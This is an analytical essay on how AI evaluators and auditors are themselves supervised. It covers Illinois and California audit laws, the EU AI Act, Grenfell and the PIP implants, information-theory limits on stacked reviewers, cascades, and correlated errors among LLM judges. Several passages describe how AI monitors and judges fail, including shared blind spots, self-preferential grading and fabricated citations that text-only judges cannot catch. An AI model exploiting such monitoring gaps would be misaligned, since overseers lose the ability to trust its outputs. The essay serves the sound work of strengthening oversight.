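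Illinois was the first state to make the audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes this duty on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements for a safety framework. The company writes this framework itself, setting out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so it writes much of the standard it has to meet.

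The auditor must have "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety", but the law firm's summary mentions no body that decides who meets this requirement. In practice the developer would decide when it hires the auditor, and the state could object afterwards. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General receive only a redacted copy of the audit report, although the developer must keep the full version. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. NetChoice, an industry association, complained in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for this work. It had an interest in defeating the bill, but the dates support part of its complaint. The first Illinois audits are due in the same month as California's deadline for defining a qualified auditor,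 and a year before California's register opens.

Federal supervision still depends on voluntary promises. The six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor as part of a White House accord of 29 September 2026, which also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but the accord alone would not let that person demand an auditor's working papers or a copy of a model. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would put testing requirements into federal law, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

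### Europe's longer sequence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more layers. It places extra duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, typically a private testing or certification company. Each member state's notifying authority authorises and monitors these bodies, but may leave the assessment and monitoring to the national accreditation body.

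The accreditation bodies supervise one another. A 2008 EU regulation requires each to undergo peer evaluation, in which assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies examine its procedures and watch it assess a laboratory or certification company. Authorities across the EU must recognise the work of bodies that pass.

Peer evaluation makes the sequence circular, but this is better than a regulator and an evaluator each citing the other's approval, because the peers gather first-hand evidence. That evidence, however, concerns the accreditation body's work. A Spanish assessor might watch a Danish accreditation body inspect a certification company and rightly conclude that the inspection was thorough, but she would learn nothing about whether a face recognition system the company had certified can tell two brothers apart.

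The notified body, at the bottom of the sequence, has the strongest powers to examine an AI system. The Act allows it to see training and test data where its task requires this, and to examine the trained model once other reasonable means have been exhausted. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Those higher up can suspend it or send investigators to check whether it tested properly. The European Commission can also investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt and, if the member state fails to act, withdraw the body's authorisation.

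Most high-risk uses listed in the Act never enter this sequence. The provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system assesses its own product and declares that it complies. The state checks directly through market surveillance authorities, national regulators that look for unsafe or non-compliant products already on sale. They can demand documents and data, and source code in limited circumstances. They don't need to trust the notified body or its accreditors, so the chain of evaluators could end with them for a specific question about one system. But they usually arrive after the system is in use, which is late for the worst risks.

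General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules with no notified bodies. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must test it and reduce the risks it finds. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents it has requested are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Models do not need its approval before release, but the Commission can fine developers. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 calls for outside evaluation before release, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Nobody licenses these outside evaluators, but a short chain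 with a capable tester at the top, here the AI Office, may be better than a long one in which each party inspects only the party below, provided that the tester uses its powers.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a new body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its standards.

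The AI version would be a non-profit organisation that sets standards for auditors, checks compliance, and can fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Governments would approve the standards. To make it harder for one country to control the body, several governments could appoint and remove board members. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the seats. Because the body would be outside the civil service, it could pay salaries closer to those in the industry it oversees.

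The most useful part of the proposal may be an inspection method in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access as the first. PCAOB inspectors normally read an audit firm's working papers and question its staff. They can find out whether the firm counted the stock in a client's warehouse, but they do not count it themselves. A repeat audit would produce new first-hand evidence about the AI system, and could show that the original verdict was wrong even when the paperwork was in order.

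Repeating audits to check them would be easier in AI than in finance because there are so few AI audits. Suppose an audit firm carries out 40 audits a year and three are seriously wrong. A supervisor that repeats four at random has only about a 28 per cent chance of picking any of the three. Illinois's law might require fewer than ten AI audits a year, so a supervisor could repeat several or even all of them. A second auditor with the same access would still miss anything that the developer hid from both.

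Inspections also depend on surprise. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked the files in advance. A body supervising AI evaluators would have even more trouble keeping its plans secret, because it would need the developer's help to rerun the model.

The proposal still requires trusting somebody at the top. Governments would approve the standards without necessarily being able to judge them, and could remove a weak board only if they noticed the weakness. A few published repeat audits would give them some evidence to judge by.

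| Arrangement | Who approves the evaluator | Where supervision stops | Can the top body test a model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency, for auditors that apply | The agency and the legislature | The law gives them no such power |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register | The agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The law gives them no such power |
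| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, when it hires | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Their part in the audit is to receive a redacted report |
| White House accord | No licensing scheme with legal force | An overseer whom the president names | Not under the accord alone |
| EU, high-risk systems | National notifying authority | Peer evaluation, with the Commission able to investigate notified bodies | Peers do not; market surveillance authorities can |
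| EU, general-purpose models | Nobody | AI Office | Yes |
| PCAOB-style body | The new body | Governments that approve its standards | It could have a second auditor repeat the tests |

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, which burns readily, over foam insulation that also burns. Several layers of checks were supposed to protect residents from such products. The public inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explained how each of them failed.

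Arconic made the panels. Fire tests had shown that they performed much worse when folded into box-shaped cassettes, as at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. Arconic concealed this from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certification body. The BBA issued a certificate that designers read as approval for both forms. The inquiry found that this kind of dishonesty succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent, and that the BBA was too willing to accommodate the manufacturers that paid for its certificates.

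Celotex, which made most of the insulation, arranged a full-scale fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a well-known laboratory. The test wall contained fire-resistant boards in critical places, which helped it to pass. The BRE's report did not mention the boards, so even a buyer who read the whole report carefully would have misunderstood what the laboratory had tested. The inquiry found that the BRE was complicit.

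The local council's building control department had to decide whether the finished tower would comply with the building regulations. The inquiry found that the department did not properly scrutinise the design or the choice of materials. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each assumed somebody else was responsible for fire safety.

UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, supervised the certification bodies and laboratories. It sometimes failed to follow its own policies and did not always pursue the problems it found. The inquiry also concluded that UKAS relied too much on the candour and cooperation of the organisations it assessed.

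More rigorous accreditation would have helped more with the extra boards than with Arconic's withheld results. People at the BRE knew about the boards, so a UKAS assessor who compared the laboratory's own test records with its final report could have found them. But Arconic had kept its worst results from the BBA, so an assessor could not have found them in the BBA's file. An AI supervisor would have the same problem if a developer withheld a test result from its evaluator. The supervisor would need access to the developer as well as the evaluator, or a test of its own.

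Nobody had tested this type of panel with this type of foam for Grenfell before residents were living behind them, although such a test was possible. Some weeks after the fire, the government commissioned a full-scale test of a wall that combined the two. The BRE, again the laboratory, stopped the test in under nine minutes because the flames had reached the top of the rig.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying products. In 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but not to give it that job, because a body that both issues certificates and polices them would have a conflict of interest. The worry is reasonable, but a regulator can buy products and fire-test them without issuing certificates.

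### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. It had approval to use medical-grade silicone gel but secretly filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. EU law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for making the implants consistently and safely. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification company.

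TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or order tests on the implants. An auditor who compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales might well have noticed the discrepancy. The fraud came to light in 2010, when French health inspectors went to the factory.

One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice as C-219/15. In 2017 the court ruled that EU law placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients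 can claim damages from them.

A notified body that has no duty to investigate until it receives evidence of a problem may never receive that evidence. PIP knew when TÜV Rheinland's auditors were coming and what they would ask for. A dishonest factory with a few days to prepare could produce as tidy a file as an honest one, so patients could learn very little about the gel from TÜV Rheinland's approval.

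The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a certified provider's quality system and allows the notified body to run further tests during those audits, but it does not require any visit to be unannounced. The equivalent of an unannounced visit for AI might be for the notified body to download a copy of the model from the servers that customers use, on a day the developer did not choose.

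### Private auditors under public supervision

Neither failure shows that private evaluators are a mistake in general. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues for them by analogy with financial audits. If the law required Walmart to publish its income but nobody audited the figure, investors would have little reason to believe it. The newsletter compares AI companies to this imaginary Walmart, because laws in California and New York require them to publish safety policies but provide no way to verify that the companies follow them. In finance, private firms audit companies against standards that a private non-profit writes and a federal regulator oversees. Audits are also fairly cheap. The newsletter estimates that fees average less than 0.1 per cent of a listed company's revenue, although an AI system did much of that calculation.

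The newsletter also expresses doubt that officials could currently write good safety rules for frontier AI, and predicts that technologists will work out the standards first. Private evaluators can hire quickly and change a test within weeks. The difficulty with the analogy is that accountants had largely agreed on what counts as income before anybody relied on them to check it, while AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on what counts as safe enough. Even Fathom, a non-profit that the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source, writes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field is still young.

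In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl objects to Fathom's proposal for licensed private verifiers. He argues that developers will favour whichever verifier meets the government's minimum most quickly and cheaply. A stricter verifier would lose customers at once, while any penalty for laxity might come years later and be too small to matter. His main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government approval. He adds that customers may not push for strict checks either, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

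Fathom's plan would have partly protected certified developers from liability. California's final law dropped that protection, so developers would gain less from a lax certificate than Scholl feared. His argument about competition still applies, perhaps more strongly in Illinois, where every large developer has to hire somebody. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

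Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl replies that it would also remove the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods, since a better verifier would win no more work than a mediocre one. This seems right about a pure lottery, but there are other ways to take the choice away from developers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests appointing firms from a pool of auditors according to their expertise. If a public body made the appointments and based them partly on how well a firm's earlier audits held up when repeated, firms would have a reason to be good at finding faults, but the public body would need to be able to recognise a good audit.

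Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft, financial reporting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where possible harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. The study did not measure whether the audits worked, so it cannot prove that public auditing is better.

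By their criteria, frontier AI looks more like aviation. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle company governance, security and tests that only put questions to the model, under public supervision. This is probably the best division available, because a public body that tests some models itself will be better at judging tests run by others. It could also check a private auditor's report against its own results instead of relying only on the auditor's credentials.

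It would cost much more than a register. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. The staff also need the means to run the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three joint testing exercises by government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. There is no record that it ran any of the models.

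## Why more reviewers of the same report add no evidence

Most of the supervisors in the California, Illinois and EU schemes would read an evaluator's documents without running the model themselves. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing reveals about another, limits how much these readers can add to the evidence in those documents.

Call the true condition of the AI system S, the developer's report R and a reviewer's verdict V. Suppose the reviewer learns about the system only through the report. The three then form a Markov chain, written S → R → V, which means that for anyone who already has the report, the verdict reveals nothing more about the system. The data processing inequality states that in any such chain

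I(S; V) ≤ I(S; R).

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The report's information about the system equals the verdict's information about it plus whatever the report would add for someone who had seen only the verdict. That addition cannot be negative, so the verdict cannot contain more information about the system than the report does. Xie writes in *Lecture 4*, from a university course on information theory, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The same limit applies at each further step, so a third reviewer who reads only the second reviewer's letter cannot know more about the system than that letter reveals.

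The inequality allows a summary to be as informative as the full report on some questions, even if it is much less informative on others. If somebody tosses a bent coin 500 times, the number of heads reveals as much about how bent it is as the full list of tosses. A regulator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous answers may likewise need only the total number of dangerous answers, provided the test questions are all alike. That total would not show which subjects lead to dangerous answers.

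### One test counted four times

Suppose one system in ten has a dangerous flaw. The developer's test catches the flaw 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe systems. Among 1,000 systems, 100 have the flaw and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe systems, 810 pass. A system that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being flawed, or about 2.4 per cent.

Three reviewers read the report and endorse it. They would have endorsed the same report whether the system was one of the 20 flawed systems that passed or one of the 810 sound ones, so the probability of a flaw stays at 2.4 per cent. But a reader who sees four organisations' names under "pass" may treat them as four separate tests and multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.2/0.9 for each one.

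| Approvals so far | Actual chance of a flaw | Chance if the reader counts each approval as a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| First reviewer | 2.4% | 0.55% |
| Second reviewer | 2.4% | 0.12% |
| Third reviewer | 2.4% | 0.03% |

The last figure is too low by a factor of nearly 90. Someone who releases systems only when the risk is below one in a thousand would release this one, although the real risk is about one in 40.

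The right-hand column would be correct if each organisation had run its own test and their errors were independent, though evaluators who run their own tests can still make the same mistakes. With independent errors, repeating the test once would reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.55 per cent, which no number of endorsements could do. In terms of the inequality, the repeat is a second observation of the system. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the corresponding rule as "more data, more info", meaning that adding an observation to existing data can never reduce the information.

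### What handovers lose

So far, every reviewer has passed the verdict on perfectly. In practice, an executive summary may leave out a caveat, or a press release may turn "we found no evidence of danger" into "the model is safe". An exercise from the Swiss university EPFL shows how quickly such errors build up. If a yes-or-no message has a probability p of being reversed at each handover, its probability of arriving wrong after n handovers is

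½ × (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ).

With p at 10 per cent, the message is right 90 per cent of the time after one handover, 82 per cent after two, 76 per cent after three and 70 per cent after four. The errors partly cancel, because a second reversal restores the original message, but accuracy still falls towards 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss.

In the example, someone who hears "pass" after four such handovers should put the chance of a flaw at about 5.9 per cent. The developer's test had lowered that chance by 7.6 percentage points, and the handovers undid nearly half of that reduction even though nobody lied.

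Random reversal is a crude model of how institutions garble reports. Warnings seem more likely to soften as they are passed on than approvals are to harden into warnings. Suppose instead that each handover turns one warning in ten into an approval, and never the reverse. After four handovers, about a third of the warnings have disappeared, and an approval leaves a 5.3 per cent chance of a flaw. A warning that does arrive is as strong evidence of a flaw as it was at the start, so a reader who suspects this kind of loss should give approvals less weight and warnings their full weight.

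The basic inequality shows only that information cannot grow along the chain. Stronger versions quantify the least information a particular noisy link must lose. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) surveys these and discusses how to combine the losses at each link into a single limit for a whole network. To use such a result, an AI regulator would need to know how often each party garbles what it receives, which it could learn only by comparing summaries with the original results.

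### Judges stacked on judges

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to the supervision of AI models. Their supervisor sees a model's answers as text and has a limited budget for checking them. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model could give the same plausible answer whether it was correctly reporting a real study or inventing one. If looking up the study would exceed the budget, the supervisor cannot tell which the model did.

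One might hope that a second judge could supervise the first, and a third the second. Mason and Anand's Observation Monotonicity Lemma rules this out under two assumptions: every judge works from text alone, and each can act only on what the previous layer passes to it. Whatever judge i + 1 observes is then a fixed function of what judge i observed:

Obs(i + 1) = f(Obs(i)).

The first judge receives the same input in both worlds. If one judge's input is the same in both, so is the next judge's, so by induction every judge receives the same input in both worlds. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts doesn't help, because a judge with the same input has no reason to give one world a higher score than the other.

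Mason and Anand had a computer check the proofs, but this shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. The central step is little more than the observation that a function gives the same output for the same input. The substantive question is whether real layers of supervision work this way, and Mason and Anand acknowledge that their argument for this is informal. The lemma also describes an extreme case, in which the first judge can learn nothing about whether the answer is true. The data processing inequality covers the more usual case, in which the first judge learns something and later reviewers can only preserve or lose that information.

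The lemma does not apply to a layer with its own access to the system. Mason and Anand exclude from it arrangements in which a first judge picks out suspicious answers and a second goes back to the original, as well as those that pass along extra evidence, such as a record of which documents the model retrieved. Their own experiment used such arrangements on 800 answers from four small language models. Without any checking, 75.8 per cent of the answers were acceptable. When a judge sent the longest 30 per cent for a full check, the figure rose to 87.6 per cent. Choosing answers by a measure of the model's internal uncertainty, and looking up citations separately, raised it to 91.8 per cent. Length is a poor clue that anyone can see from the text, but selecting by length still achieved most of the gain because the full check compared the selected answers with the facts.

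### How evaluators come to ignore their own evidence

Even when reviewers have evidence of their own, it may not reach anyone else. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everybody knows that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one, and B 49 per cent. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first.

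The first person goes to A. The second person can work out what the first tip was, and it cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51 per cent and also goes to A. But she would have gone there whichever tip she had received, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons in the same way. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B and so would everyone after him. Banerjee calls the harm the second person does to those behind her a "herd externality".

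Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, studied the same effect independently. In an informational cascade, each person's best choice is to copy the one before, whatever their own evidence suggests. The paper's basic model applies fairly easily to AI evaluators. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each evaluator runs a private test that is right three times in four. The evaluators decide in turn, and each announces only whether it approves.

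The first evaluator gets a good result and approves. The second also approves, either because it got a good result or because it got a bad one that balanced the first approval, and then tossed a coin. The third evaluator gets a bad result. The first approval makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of safety. The second raises them only to 4.2 to 1, since it may have come from a coin toss. The third evaluator's own bad result divides this by three, which leaves 1.4 to 1. The odds still favour safety, so it approves. The fourth evaluator knows that the third would have approved whatever its result, so it also starts from 4.2 to 1 before counting its own result, as does every later evaluator.

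Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, with tests of this quality, a line of 1,000 people settles on the right answer about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one person acting alone. The other 999 people therefore add only about six percentage points. If everyone could see the earlier test results instead of just the decisions, a long enough run of bad results would change people's minds.

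A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose that after 1,000 approvals someone publishes a new test that indicates danger and is right 70 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the evaluators' own tests. The odds in favour of safety fall from 4.2:1 to 1.8:1. The next evaluator will now object if its own result is bad and approve if it is good, so its decision again provides evidence. The new test only has to outweigh the last bit of evidence from before the copying began, because the later approvals added none. A misleading test could break a correct cascade just as easily, but repeated disclosures make the correct outcome more likely. In the same model, an average of one public result per 1,000 people raises the chance of ending up right from 81 to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98 per cent.

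Both papers describe idealised decision-makers, and AI evaluators usually publish more than their approval. Cascades should therefore be weaker where evaluators release their results, and more likely where redactions leave readers with little except the verdict.

The order of decisions matters too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the person with the most accurate evidence goes first, everyone else immediately follows, and they suggest that it may be better for the least informed to decide first. In AI oversight, the developer, which knows the most and has a product to sell, announces its conclusion first. Banerjee finds that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Evaluators could similarly record their own results and a provisional verdict before they read the developer's risk report.

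### What a careful review can find

Reviewers who only read reports do find real problems, as METR did in Anthropic's February risk report. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the figure of 2.4 per cent applies when readers already know how reliable the developer's test is, and they usually don't.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the developer ran the test badly, say with the safety filters on, so that every system passed. A reader who knows this but sees only the word "pass" should put the chance of a flaw at 4.2 per cent. A competent reviewer can then better inform the public by reading the methods section. The chance goes back to 10 per cent if she finds that the filters were on, since the test was then worthless, and falls to 2.4 per cent if she can establish that the test was sound.

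She can do this because she knows how such tests go wrong, and that knowledge was not in the report. Strictly, the original inequality no longer applies, because her verdict doesn't depend on the system through the report alone. Her verdict is now limited by the information in the report and her expertise together. She can learn much more from the report than a layperson would, but she still has no new observation of the system.

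It also matters whether a reviewer can see the original answers. Mason and Anand first graded their models' answers with a simple program that searched for expected phrases, and it was right only 68.8 per cent of the time. For example, it failed to count "not a real syndrome" as a denial. They then graded the same answers again with a more careful method, which agreed with a human check on 75 of 80 answers, although the human was one of the two researchers. A reviewer who had only the first program's scores could not have made that correction.

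A reviewer may also notice that evidence is missing. If a report on biological risk includes no results from tests with the filters off, she can say so, and readers should become less confident in its conclusion. Somebody still has to run those tests to learn what they would show. Her objection may well prompt someone to do so, which is probably one of the most useful things a review can do, but the new evidence comes from the tests.

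Further reviewers can catch what the first one missed, but each adds less than the one before. Suppose each has an even chance of spotting a badly run test, independently of the others, and never objects to a sound one. One endorsement lowers the chance that the system is flawed from 4.2 to 3.4 per cent, a second to 2.9 and a third to 2.7. No number of endorsements lowers it below 2.4 per cent. Passing a second test would lower it to 1.7 per cent, even if that test had an independent one in five chance of being worthless.

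## When separate evaluators share the same errors

A second evaluator that runs its own tests, rather than endorsing the first one's report, can find flaws the first one missed. But it may also miss the same flaw for the same reason. For example, if two evaluators with separate access and staff question a model about dangerous biology only in English, both will pass it even if its safeguards fail only in Swahili.

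The classic argument for using several evaluators is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and errs independently. A majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each evaluator is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of nine about 98 per cent.

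Evaluators are independent here if, for a system with a given flaw, one evaluator's miss does not make another's miss more likely. Good evaluators can meet this condition and still agree often, because they are often both right. Without it, the theorem gives no guarantee. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) notes that voters with correlated errors can even do worse than individuals.

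### One cause, several misses

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A flood could disable all three of a power station's emergency pumps if they are in the same room, even though losing all three seems very unlikely. Their common-cause model therefore divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every component at once.

Suppose three evaluators each miss a certain kind of flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause. That cause operates 6 per cent of the time, and then everyone misses the flaw. The rest of the time, each evaluator misses it independently with a probability of about 14.9 per cent, which keeps the individual total at 20. The chance that all three miss it is

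0.06 + 0.94 × 0.149³ ≈ 0.063.

| Number of evaluators | All miss the flaw, independent errors | All miss the flaw, 30% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

Adding evaluators, or training them until they make no errors of their own, cannot bring the right-hand column below 6 per cent, because the shared cause would remain. Reducing the shared part from 30 to 10 per cent of misses would help more. The chance that all three evaluators miss the flaw would then fall to 2.6 per cent, even if each still missed one flaw in five.

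### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models are the easiest evaluators to test for shared errors, because researchers can give dozens of them the same thousands of questions. The results matter for oversight because developers and external evaluators use AI judges, models that grade or review the output of other models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate for pairs drawn from 349 models was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

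Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

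Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. They called it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It starts with the probability that two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options, and corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

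CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean they make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right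 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation and explained that it arises when a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer.

Kohli converted such correlations into a number of votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about

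k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. He tested nine models from seven families on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

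Larger panels did not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three collections of items and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Models also tend to make the same errors when forecasting events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical of human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

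A panel can still be useful when its judges share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the family helped more than changing the instructions.

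### Shared errors or hard questions

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes what such correlations show. It reanalyses the two sets of multiple-choice questions used in the Kim study, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote. Its main objection is that the earlier baselines did not account for how hard each question was. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to share errors, even if they have nothing else in common.

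Jo and colleagues therefore used a standard model from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. Once they accounted for difficulty, the correlations among the 72 models in one dataset shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a similar objection to claims that models write alike. Two answers to the same prompt will share a language and a topic anyway, and the apparent excess similarity shrinks when the comparison accounts for this.

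But the correction can hide real shared errors, because it infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model had learned the same falsehood, the question would look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. They proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement, and concluded that the data on those 72 models cannot settle the matter. The other dataset, of 451 models, does show some real shared structure, because its models cluster into two groups by developer rather than by the subjects they are good at.

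Kohli's study partly avoids this circularity by estimating difficulty from how much people disagreed about each item. Difficulty measured this way left at least about two-thirds of the gap between actual and independent accuracy unexplained. However, the items that confuse people may not be the ones that confuse models.

The dispute over whether shared errors come from shared training or from flaws that are hard to detect matters less for judging a panel's reliability than for choosing a remedy. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each of three evaluators misses 4 per cent of the easy ones and 36 per cent of the hard ones, or 20 per cent overall. Even if only difficulty links their errors, all three miss a flaw 2.3 per cent of the time, nearly three times the 0.8 per cent expected if their errors were independent. If shared training causes the misses, a differently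 trained evaluator should help, but if difficulty is the cause, all the evaluators need a better test.

### More checking and less reliability

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that economic pressure will push companies towards correlated checks. Computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, but human time and experience limit how much of that work people can verify, so the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check grows. This gap makes it tempting to use AI to check AI, which Catalini and colleagues warn produces false confidence because the two systems' blind spots are correlated.

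If an AI reviewer shares blind spots with the model it checks, a company could verify more of its output and still end up with less reliable output. Suppose some AI-written software contains 100 serious faults. Human reviewers have time to read half of it and catch 80 per cent of the faults in that half, so 60 remain. The company replaces them with an AI reviewer that reads everything. If 70 of the faults come from shared blind spots, the AI reviewer misses those and catches 90 per cent of the other 30, so 73 remain. The company now reviews twice as much of the software, but over a fifth more faults remain.

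Whether this happens depends on how much the blind spots overlap. With these numbers, the AI reviewer would leave fewer faults than the human reviewers if it shared fewer than about 56 of the 100 blind spots. Catalini and colleagues offer an economic model but do not measure that overlap.

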